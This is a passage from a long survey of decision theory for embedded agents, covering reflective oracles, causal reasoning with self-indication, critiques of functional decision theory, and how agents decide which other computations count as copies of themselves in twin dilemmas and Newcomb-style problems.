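In many situations an agent sees only part of what the others do and has to learn its own rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar convergence theorem for this setting, but it implies much less about how well the agents do. They show that *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent that believes departing from its present policy would be catastrophic never departs from it, and so never finds out that the belief is wrong. A logical inductor had the same difficulty with its estimate for an action that the agent didn't take.

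An agent can also cooperate with its twin for a mistaken reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that gives probability α to an environment that copies its action. This agent thinks that cooperating will *cause* the other player to cooperate. Against its twin, it starts to cooperate under the same condition on α as the embedded agent. Its causal belief is false, but every round confirms it. An agent that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself therefore may not understand why their choices match. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports the hypothesis of an identical agent better than the ad hoc hypothesis of an environment that copies actions.

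They recommend more active exploration to correct false beliefs about untried actions. One candidate is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. They leave adapting this method to embedded agents for future work. The results of Bell and colleagues suggest that this will be difficult if twins explore independently.

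### A predictor that can predict itself

The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy when agents predict each other. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow, and works out its own best response. That response may be missing from the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs, which may change that agent's best response to one missing from the first agent's list. To satisfy the condition, each list must contain the policy that the other agent chooses when reasoning with its own list.

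AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, plans perfectly and predicts with a Solomonoff prior over computable environments. But AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include any universe that contains such an agent. The same problem arises for embedded agents.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this with imaginary devices that answer questions about the programs that can consult them. The first is the *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. It answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number. A program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering this question at random, with equal chances of yes and no. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer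 is wrong.

Meulemans and colleagues also introduce a second device, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. It answers questions about the predictions of a single universal predictor, which itself averages over all the programs that can consult it. The two devices have different drawbacks:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never produce an output | The oracle may assign their missing probability to either output | They add nothing to the prediction |
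| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Consultations | Unlimited | A limited number for each action |
| Planning | Over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

With a reflective oracle, one or more agents embedded in a universe have that universe among their hypotheses, provided that the rest of it can also run with the oracle's help. The grain of truth can then be proved rather than assumed, and the convergence result for partly observed worlds follows. The inductor gives a similar result if the agents look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time.

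None of these agents could run on a real computer. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, but it may never be able to tell how close they are. A program can likewise only approximate the Solomonoff prior from below.

The difficulty remains when an agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses its prediction of its own behaviour to estimate what happens after that. Earlier researchers conjectured that, under any reasonable set of hypotheses, such an agent would gradually learn to plan as well as one that looked infinitely far ahead. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for the Solomonoff prior. For any fixed number of steps, they construct a computable environment and a choice of programming language for which the agent never learns the best response to its own beliefs, even though the true universe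 is among its hypotheses.

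## Views that do without logical consequences

Proof search, logical graphs, market prices and learned priors are ways of estimating how other computations would differ if the agent's output were different. Some decision theorists deny that a rational agent needs this estimate. They propose deriving the same choices from ordinary causation, from supposing something about the agent that could have been true, or from commitments made in advance.

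### Causal reasons to take one box

A predictor can find out what an agent will do by simulating it. The simulation must receive the same input as the agent, so an agent facing Newcomb's boxes may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this observation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. This assumes that the simulation cares about what the real agent will receive.

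The calculation uses only ordinary causes. Depending on where it is, the agent influences either the prediction or its own final payment, whereas under FDT one output determines both.

A causal agent can also pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulation. An agent that hears "heads" may be the real one after the coin landed heads, or a simulation that Omega is running after the coin landed tails. Paying loses $100 in the first case and gains $10,000 in the second, so if the two cases are equally likely, paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing. UDT1 reached the same margin, $5,050 for paying against $100 for refusing, by not updating on the toss. The causal agent does update, but hearing "heads" gives it no evidence of how the coin landed, because the simulation hears "heads" too.

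An agent needs a rule for dividing its credence among possible worlds if some contain more instances of it than others. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the agent's credence that it is in a particular situation is proportional to the expected number of times that an agent with the same observations is in that situation. The sleeper follows this rule if she gives tails odds of 2 to 1 because tails would wake her twice.

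Cooper and colleagues apply it to a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Each of these situations occurs half a time on average, so the causal agent gives each a credence of one third and calculates that one-boxing is better by about $332,667. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is one and a half times the causal agent's figure, which is also the expected number of times the agent decides.

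### Why the best policy passes the causal test

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) showed that the agreement is general. In a memoryless environment, the agent's policy can respond only to its current observation. The agent may randomise, and it draws each action independently. Taylor proved that if a policy is best in advance, so that UDT could recommend it, then it is also ratifiable for a CDT agent that uses SIA. This means that an agent that expects to follow the policy never finds another action better than the ones it takes.

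The proof considers a small change to the policy:

1. Suppose that the best policy sometimes takes action *a* on some observation, but that a CDT agent using SIA would prefer *b*.
2. Move a tiny probability ε from *a* to *b*. The agent then acts slightly differently in every situation that presents this observation.
3. The change in expected utility is roughly ε times a sum over those situations. Each term is the expected number of times the situation occurs, multiplied by what *b* would causally gain over *a* there.
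4. SIA credences are proportional to those expected numbers, so the sum is positive exactly when the CDT agent prefers *b*.
5. The new policy is therefore better than the best policy, which is impossible.

The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a version of this result in 1997. The converse is false. Ratifiability requires only that the initial rate of change in expected utility isn't positive as the policy shifts towards any other action. A mediocre policy can meet this condition, and so can the worst one if the rate there is zero. Taylor compares this to a cooperative game, in which the players can be stuck at a Nash equilibrium that is bad for all of them. She leaves open how to extend the result to problems such as "agent simulates predictor", where it matters what the agent has already worked out.

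### Three copies and a button

An example in *Operationalizing FDT* shows where causal reasoning falls short. It has the same button and the same three identical, deterministic runs as Hebbar's problem with a penalty that could never occur. The agent again receives a prize if at least two copies press, but now it pays 1 for every copy that does. Hebbar set the prize at $1,000, and a commenter lowered it to 5, which gives these shared payoffs:

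| Copies that press | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

If all three copies press, the payoff is 2. But a copy that is certain the other two will press can raise the payoff to 3 by not pressing. If it is certain that neither will press, pressing would lower the payoff from 0 to −1. Pressing helps only if exactly one of the others presses, and a copy that knows all three are identical and deterministic gives this a probability of zero. So it never presses, and the agent gets 0. Uncertainty about which copy it is makes no difference, since all three are in the same position. A follower of a logical decision theory compares the payoff of 0 when no copy presses with the payoff of 2 when all three do, so it presses.

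The causal agent does better if the copies can randomise independently. When each presses with probability *p*, the average payoff is 15*p*² − 10*p*³ − 3*p*. This reaches a maximum of about 2.16 when *p* is about 0.887, slightly more than if all three always pressed. At that *p*, the probability that exactly one of the other two presses is 0.2, so pressing gains 5 × 0.2 on average. This equals its cost of 1, so each copy is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. The best policy is therefore ratifiable, as Taylor's theorem requires.

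An indifferent copy has no reason to deviate from pressing with probability 0.887, but also no reason to prefer that probability to any other. Never pressing is also ratifiable, and a participant in the discussion noted that it is more robust than pressing with probability 0.887. Pressing with probability 0.113 is ratifiable too, although it loses about 0.16 on average and is the worst policy available. To choose among the ratifiable policies, the agent has to compare their values in advance, which is the calculation UDT already requires.

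A causal theorist can answer that certainty about one's copies is unrealistic. With a prize of $1,000, a copy will press if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the others will press. But if the copies really are identical, the agent wins only because it doubts something true. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares make the general objection that CDT treats correlations that matter to a decision as spurious.

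### Predictors that run no simulation

Many predictors work from notes, brain scans or knowledge of similar people, and contain nothing an agent could mistake itself for. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether an agent could be a particular thing depends only on how that thing behaves. If so, when something is certain to act as the agent does, the agent should treat it like an exact copy of itself.

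To find out how far this idea extends, they describe each related part of the world by a *dependence function* F. If the agent takes an action with probability *p*, the other party does so with probability F(*p*). In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. She believes that

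F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, and with probability 5/6 did what the majority of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and assign credence 6/7 to being a simulation. The best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, is then ratifiable. Never cooperating is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

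An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions that one can write without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues have two answers for other cases. If F is continuous, increasingly large numbers of simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of ratifiable policies for the approximations approaches the best policies for the original problem. If F is differentiable, the agent doesn't need to imagine simulations at all. It can use a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), which works as follows:

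1. Ask how the other party's behaviour would change if the agent's policy shifted slightly towards some action *a*.
2. Describe the change by a weight ρ and a response τ(*a*), so that the other party moves towards τ(*a*) at ρ times the rate at which the agent moves towards *a*.
3. Give each situation in which that party acts a credence proportional to ρ times the expected number of times it occurs.
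4. Assume that doing *a* in that situation would cause the response τ(*a*).

For example, suppose the 75% predictor studies the agent's past instead of tossing a coin. The agent can give the prediction a weight of 1, and so have a credence of one half that it is the prediction rather than the real agent. If it is the prediction, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000, so one-boxing is better by $249,500 on average. Cooper and colleagues prove that, whenever F is differentiable, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable for a CDT agent with these beliefs.

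The weights aren't unique. The agent could give the prediction a weight of 2 and halve the effect of acting in the prediction. Its credence in being the prediction would rise to two thirds, but the same policies would be ratifiable. This credence is hard to regard as a belief about where the agent is, since no fact about the predictor determines it.

The approach also has a limit when F jumps, as it does for a predictor who fills the box only if the agent is certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. They count a rule as reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats acting in that copy's position as affecting what the copy does, and gives no credence to situations that never occur. They also show that they can't drop the assumption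 that the other parties, given their policies, randomise independently at each decision.

### What the causal agent still has to know

Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If a causal agent considers only situations with its own observations, it is certain that it isn't the twin with the other shoes, so it defects. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the agent give credence to being something that receives different observations. The response τ can also translate between action labels when a counterpart's corresponding actions have different names.

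This makes it possible to treat Row and Column causally. Row has a credence of 0.5 that it is Column's program S′, and assumes that choosing "top" there would cause S′ to play "left". Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff by 2, and Row's own cooperation lowers it by 1, so top is better by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Row cooperates, but only because it already believes that S′ plays left when S plays top. If it believed that S′ ignored its choice, the first term would be zero and Row would defect.

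A defender of logical decision theory can reply that F contains the information the causal agent was supposed to do without. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open where the dependence comes from and take F as given, just as Yudkowsky and Soares take their graph as given. F also describes what the other party would do if the agent followed policies it doesn't follow. For a deterministic agent that knows its own code, those policies include outputs its code can't produce. GGT replaces an intervention on a mathematical fact with an act at an uncertain location, but someone still has to work out which programs depend on the agent, and how.

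### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives three objections to supposing that a function returned something it doesn't return. First, mathematicians who suppose something false to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned that way, two-boxing would imply an empty box, a full box and a box containing a round square. Second, the agent's probabilities may become incoherent, because the agent remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Third, it is unclear what else to hold fixed. If changing FDT's output in one problem could change its output in another, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in the other problem.

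His alternative supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", avoids these worries because it could have been true. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would probably have recognised an agent of that kind and filled the box.

This supposition is also narrower than FDT's. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz finds this absurd. A supposition about the man's own character would presumably not change his father's decision.

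One reader replied that if each generation decides as the last did, a family that declines to have children would never produce the man in the story. If the generations' decisions only probably match, the reader argued, following FDT at least makes it more likely that he exists. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

However, if Row makes only the narrower supposition that Row is a cooperative sort of agent, nothing follows about a separately written program in another room. Row must also suppose that Column is of the corresponding kind, which is the inference logical decision theories were meant to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected their own variant, FDT′, for much the same reason.

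### When the supposition is impossible

Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* makes Schwarz's point more precise by separating two readings of "my algorithm". The phrase can name the particular function the agent actually runs, which could not have returned anything other than what it does. It can also be a description, like "the winner of the election", which picks out different things in different possible worlds. On the second reading, "my algorithm returns B" is true in every world where the agent runs some algorithm that returns B, and there are many such worlds. Kocurek argues that this reading is enough to get FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

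The readings are equivalent only under an assumption Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*, which requires the agent to be certain that it would still be running the same function even if its algorithm returned something different. Hardly any human satisfies this, because people don't know what algorithm they follow. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned it from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. He grants that the assumption may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code, for which FDT's proponents originally developed it.

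Even for those agents, Kocurek considers the problem solvable. Philosophers have extended the standard theory of "if" to worlds where impossible things are true, and have added nodes for mathematical facts to causal models. His own approach, developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. To find out what would follow if a certain function returned B, one considers interpretations of the function's name on which it does return B, and checks what is true on them. The agent's probabilities can stay coherent because the theorist describes them with "not" and "and" in their usual senses, even if the agent uses those words differently.

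Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory. There are a huge number of interpretations, and only some are reasonable in a given context. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs or similarity rankings lead to high utility, but he would prefer an account of how agents ought to assign the probabilities.

A defender of FDT can accept all this and still ask whether, in the twin dilemma, my twin's algorithm is also different in the worlds where mine is. Kocurek's three test cases don't include this dilemma, and calling it possible that my algorithm is different doesn't settle which other programs change with it. The description "my algorithm" refers only to mine. On the physical notion of causation that MacDermott and colleagues discuss, the twin's algorithm stays the same, and the agent defects.

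### Theories of choice or theories of commitment

Even a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, so one can read UDT and FDT as theories about which policies it would have been best to commit to. An agent that made one general commitment to act on such policies would refuse blackmail and pay the driver who rescued it from the desert, as FDT recommends. It wouldn't have to believe that its present choice could alter the contents of a box it can see, and CDT or EDT could remain the correct theory of choice for anyone who had made no commitment.

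This reading explains why the two sides keep disagreeing about some cases. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because a person who refuses is less likely to receive the threat. Schwarz replies that she has already received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He accepts that people known to follow FDT receive fewer threats, and that this would matter to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build, but he denies that it affects what she should do now.

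Schwarz thinks even the engineer could instead build a causal agent that cares about others. If each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the twin does. However, this agent would also cooperate with a program that always defects, and it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts the two-boxing because such problems practically never arise.

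A defender of FDT answered the blackmail case with an argument close to that of Cooper and colleagues. The story doesn't say whether the person receiving the threat is real or someone the blackmailer is imagining in order to predict her, and her decision affects which she is. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is the real version of himself. That is a fair answer if the blackmailer has a rough idea of his character, but it is less convincing if the blackmailer runs detailed simulations.

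The main objection to the commitment reading is that a commitment has causal effects only on what comes after it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. Nothing the agent commits to after birth can influence that prediction, so a causal reasoner has no reason to commit to one-boxing. Timing matters in the same way for twins. If an agent commits to cooperating and someone then copies it, the copy inherits the commitment, and both get 2. If the copy already exists, a private commitment lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and leaves its twin's choice unchanged, so the agent won't make one. In retro blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's updateless causal agent declined to commit for a similar reason.

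Hebbar objects that commitment is the wrong explanation even where it gives the right answer. Never having made a commitment wouldn't be a good reason to defect against one's twin. Hebbar also considers agents who cooperate with distant strangers because their choices are correlated. No earlier commitment could explain this, since the correlation has existed for the agent's whole life.

Another example separates the two readings. Very early in life, before she has thought about commitments, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Hebbar doubts that a reasoner who never updates on observations could come to know this unless burning money really did affect her survival. If she could, she might justify keeping the $10 in two ways. She might say that she would have committed to keeping it if she had considered the matter before finding the proof, but this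 relies on a commitment she never made. Or she might say that burning money doesn't cause anyone to survive, in the logical sense of "cause", but this needs an account of logical causation.

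## Which computations count as the same

All of these methods, including the causal ones, start from a belief about which other systems would act differently if the agent did. Five tests are available for deciding whether a system belongs on that list, each looser than the one before:

- It runs the same source code as the agent.
- It computes the same function, so it gives the same output for every input, by whatever steps.
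- It computes the same function once someone relabels its inputs and outputs.
- It gives the corresponding output on the inputs that matter to the problem at hand, whatever it does elsewhere.
- Its output correlates with the agent's, for any reason.

The tests admit different counterparts:

| Other party | Code | Function | Relabelled function | Relevant inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
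| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rewritten program with the same outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column's program S′, if it mirrors Row's | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program that mirrors the agent only in this game | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program that usually matches but makes its own errors | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A gene that goes with the agent's choice | No | No | No | No | Yes |

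Comparing source code is simple but too strict, since CliqueBot defects against a CliqueBot with one changed character. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares compare functions instead, treating an agent as a decision algorithm together with its beliefs and utilities. Taken literally, this makes Row and Column different, because they want different things even though they choose by the same method. To count them as the same, one has to treat the utilities as part of the input or relabel them.

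Two agents can share a calculation without sharing a whole mind. Soares gives the example of a stag hunt, in which two players can catch a valuable stag only by hunting it together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both players recognise the game, do the same short calculation and hunt the stag. If they were instead offered a bonus for drawing the same picture, they would probably fail, because each would use personal details that the other lacks. Soares concludes that the shared calculation controls both hunters and neither controls the other. On this view, whether two agents count as the same depends on the problem they face.

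### Agreement on a single input

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each program gives one of two outputs. Any two deterministic programs therefore give either the same output or opposite outputs, and swapping one program's labels makes opposite outputs match. So on a single input, every program is "the same" as every other under some relabelling. The payoffs can settle which labels correspond, but two programs may still match by accident. For example, a program that always cooperates gives the same output as a cooperating FDT agent, but it would still cooperate if the agent defected.

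Let *c* be the probability that the other party cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that the other party defects if the agent defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*c*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *d* + 3(1 − *d*), or 3 − 2*d*. Cooperating is better if *c* + *d* exceeds 1.5. If a twin matches the agent with probability *r* whatever the agent does, *c* and *d* both equal *r*, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.75.

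A twin with an *r* of 0.8 is therefore worth cooperating with. A program that cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what the agent does has a *c* of 0.9, so it matches a cooperating agent more often than the twin does. But its *d* is only 0.1, so defecting against it is worth 2.8 and cooperating 1.8. A long record of mutual cooperation is good evidence of a high *c* but almost no evidence about *d*.

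Much of the dispute between decision theories is about whether a predictor's accuracy stays the same whatever the agent does. Soares argues that one can split any problem into a case where the predictor reasons correctly and a case where she doesn't, and that the rival theories agree on how to combine the two. A reader objected that this works only if the predictor's accuracy is independent of the decision. A follower of CDT gives her twin a fixed probability *p* of cooperating, so she expects their choices to match with probability *p* if she cooperates and 1 − *p* if she defects. The two are equal only when *p* is one half. She would reject a constant match probability *r* of 0.8 as a description of her problem, because it makes the twin's choice vary with hers.

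Participants in the same forum discussion considered an "alien" program that works quite differently from the agent's own but returns the same action with probability 0.9. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.8, and defecting 1.2. The person who raised the case thought that the agent should clearly cooperate, but couldn't see how a theory based on logical causation would recommend it. One participant replied that an agent who is confident of how the alien would respond to each of her actions can ignore how it works inside. The person who raised the case answered that the two programs are then only correlated, which doesn't fit the published definition of subjunctive dependence.

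Another participant asked where the 0.9 came from. If the programs agree on 90% of all possible inputs, the agent has learned very little about this input. The figure supports cooperation if it describes how often the programs agree on problems like this one when both receive the same information. This seems right, and it makes the relevant-inputs test more demanding than it looks, because the agent needs a reason to expect agreement here that doesn't depend on already knowing what both programs will do.

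### Calculators with different symbols

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a physical fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Nothing inside the machines determines whether the foreign minus sign means what ours does, in which case the foreign calculator works out each sum and returns the negative of the answer, or marks positive numbers, in which case both calculators do the same arithmetic in different notation.

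If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols. FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another. MacAskill adds that most theories of physical computation allow many ways to map physical states to computational states, so a single process may run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different, even though it has nothing to do with the boxes.

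Defenders of the pragmatic version of FDT can accept both readings of the calculators. The machines compute the same function except that their outputs have opposite signs, and an agent who knows this can predict either machine's output from the other's, whatever the manufacturers intended. The pragmatic theory counts a correspondence only if the agent can understand it and gain by acting on it, and nobody has proposed such a correspondence between a person's decisions and the US economy.

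The calculators are therefore a weak objection to the relabelling test, but a strong one to any test that needs a single correct reading. The economy is a harder objection to dismiss, because "usable" describes what the agent can do with a correspondence and doesn't explain what makes it real. A better answer may be to limit the length of the mapping. "Flip the sign" is a short rule that one can state in advance and check on new sums. To match an economy to an algorithm, one would probably have to list the right answer for each state, so the list would be doing the computing. Meulemans and colleagues' prior already favours short relabellings for this kind of reason. But a limit on length needs a threshold or a way of giving partial credit, and the length depends on the language used.

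Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that other problems, such as reasoning about one's place among possible observers, also require facts about which computations are running. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes, a view that anyone who denies such facts must give up. Demski agrees that an acceptable theory can't imply that nearly every process runs nearly every algorithm, and he regards meeting this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

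### Programs that are almost the same

In practice, an agent and its counterpart rarely run exactly the same algorithm. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) asks whether a change in his own algorithm would change his brother's, or whether a change in the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would change Claude Opus 4.7. He understands the probability that a twin cooperates given that he does, but he sees no further fact about how one mathematical function would differ if another were different.

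He also describes a copy who was psychologically identical to the agent until the game began, and who defects. Apparently the agent should defect too. But if it defects, the two run the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. If it cooperates, they run different algorithms, so it should defect. This circle depends on using the two choices to judge whether the algorithms are the same. If the two programs must agree on this input because of how they work, the agent can't hold the copy's defection fixed while varying its own choice. If they had merely agreed up to now, the agent can hold the copy's defection fixed, and it should defect.

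Sylvester Kollin uses the problem of near-copies to argue for a version of UDT that conditions on its output and against one that intervenes on it. His argument runs as follows:

1. No real agent carries out UDT exactly. Each approximates it with its own shortcuts, for instance by estimating expected utilities from random samples.
2. Two approximations are different functions, so a logical graph gives them separate nodes. Both nodes depend on what ideal UDT recommends.
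3. An agent that intervenes on its own node leaves the other node unchanged. Defecting is then better by 1, and both agents defect.
4. An agent that conditions on its own output treats cooperating as evidence that ideal UDT recommends cooperation, and therefore that the other agent will cooperate.

Suppose an agent thinks ideal UDT is equally likely to recommend either action, and each approximation follows the recommendation with probability *a*, independently of the other. The two approximations then match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If *a* is 0.9, they match with probability 0.82, and conditioning gives cooperation an expected payoff of 1.64 and defection 1.36. If *a* is 0.8, the probability of matching falls to 0.68 and the agent defects. The agent cooperates only if that probability is above 0.75, which requires each approximation to follow the recommendation more than about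 85% of the time.

Kollin considers several ways to rescue the intervening agent. The two agents might happen to use the same approximation, but he thinks this is too unlikely to help because there are so many possible approximations. They might both solve easy problems exactly, including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate only the hard ones. He finds this somewhat realistic but expects it to be fragile too. There might also be a standard way to approximate UDT, but an agent with more computing power would have to waste some of it to follow the same standard as a weaker one.

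A more promising fix is for each agent to intervene on the ideal recommendation, which both approximations try to follow. In the numerical example, recommending cooperation is then better by 2*a* − 1, so cooperation wins if *a* is above one half. Kollin doubts that this is principled, and it does change the question, because the agent evaluates what would follow if ideal UDT gave a different answer, even though the agent produces only its own output.

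Conditioning also has a weakness here, which Kollin allows for by assuming that nothing "screens off" the correlation. If the agent already knows that ideal UDT recommends cooperation, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other agent, who cooperates with probability *a* either way. If *a* is 0.9, defecting is worth 2.8 and cooperating 1.8. So the evidential agent cooperates with its near-copy only while it is unsure of the ideal answer, or if it judges policies by the beliefs it had when it was unsure.

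Some predictors don't raise the difficulty that twins do. If a predictor models the agent's own approximation, intervening on that approximation changes the prediction, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor relies on general psychology, the intervention may not change the prediction. Kollin assumes from the start that a reasonable agent should cooperate with a similar opponent. He doesn't claim to have shown that the evidential version earns more by a neutral measure, because he thinks there is no such measure.

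### What a looser test lets in

If correlation is enough for two things to count as the same computation, the gene in the table qualifies. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who only checks whether people carry a gene correlated with two-boxing. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box is evidence of lacking the gene, so a theory that conditions on the algorithm's output recommends taking one box. It also recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Bentham's Bulldog considers counting only correlations with other algorithms, but gives a counterexample in which an algorithm detects the lesion, then damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Kollin doesn't think the lesion is a problem for the theory, because he accepts the usual reply about the agent's own inclinations. He adds that where this reply doesn't apply, the agent isn't really making a choice.

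If only shared algorithms count, however, most predictors don't run the same computation as the agent. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. Other predictors might use the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour and expect her to take it. None of them runs anything like her algorithm, so FDT would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory. Demski is willing to accept this for very weak predictors, but adds that the agent's choice might still have some link to the prediction. If a tenth of Scots had read a certain fairy tale as children, and the agent takes two boxes because she read it too, then supposing that she chooses differently might mean supposing that those readers also do, though that may be too small a change to alter the prediction.

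MacAskill makes a related objection to FDT's sharp boundaries. If a lesion-like process that fills the box is gradually made more like a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change will switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replied that any theory of expected utility has such points, because advice changes when one option's value rises from 0.999 to 1.001 and the alternative is worth 1. In that example the options are nearly equal when the advice changes, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. But if sameness is all or nothing, the value of one-boxing can jump by nearly $1,000,000. Demski's reply therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether the systems are the same and weighs both possibilities.

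In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows the pragmatic version of FDT switches between taking one box and taking both at more than one point. She takes both boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality, usually takes both if the predictor is a perceptive human, and takes one if the predictor fully simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both boxes in reality.

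### Groups in which only some agents are alike

The threshold of 0.75 comes from one payoff table. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which 20 people each send in C or D. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. In one version the organiser tells the players that they are all highly rational, and in another that they think alike about such problems. Oesterheld recommends sending C if the players think similarly enough.

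If each of the others matches a player's choice with probability *r* whatever she does, cooperating is better when 38(2*r* − 1) exceeds 5, which means *r* is above about 0.57. Suppose instead that only some of the players think as she does, and the rest choose independently. If she has three exact counterparts, she receives $6 more from them when she cooperates, at a cost of $5, so she should cooperate even if the other 16 players all defect.

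This leaves the cooperators open to free riders, a problem that members of the LessWrong forum debated using a prisoner's dilemma for three. The post that began the debate argued that agents following timeless decision theory, who can all read each other's source code, let a CDT agent exploit them and lose completely to another simple rule. To see how the exploitation works, extend the twin table so that each player starts with 1, pays 1 to cooperate and gains 2 for every other player who cooperates. Two matching agents meet one that always defects:

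| Choice of the matching pair | Each of the pair | The defector |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

The two matching agents should cooperate if each cares only about its own total score. If survival depends on scoring more than the others, cooperating is a mistake, because the third player defects and gains the most from it. Each matching agent can still infer the other's choice from its own, but it can't infer the third player's choice this way.

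One participant asked what makes two such algorithms "isomorphic" and how the agents could find out. He acknowledged that the examples avoided the problem by assuming suitably identical agents in a symmetrical game. But he argued that one agent can infer another's choice from the symmetry only if swapping their places, both in the game and in each other's utility functions, leaves the game unchanged. The matching pair meets this condition. If cooperating reduced one agent's payoff by 3 instead of 1, swapping them would change the game. She would get 0 from joint cooperation but 1 from joint defection, so her partner would be wrong to expect her to cooperate.

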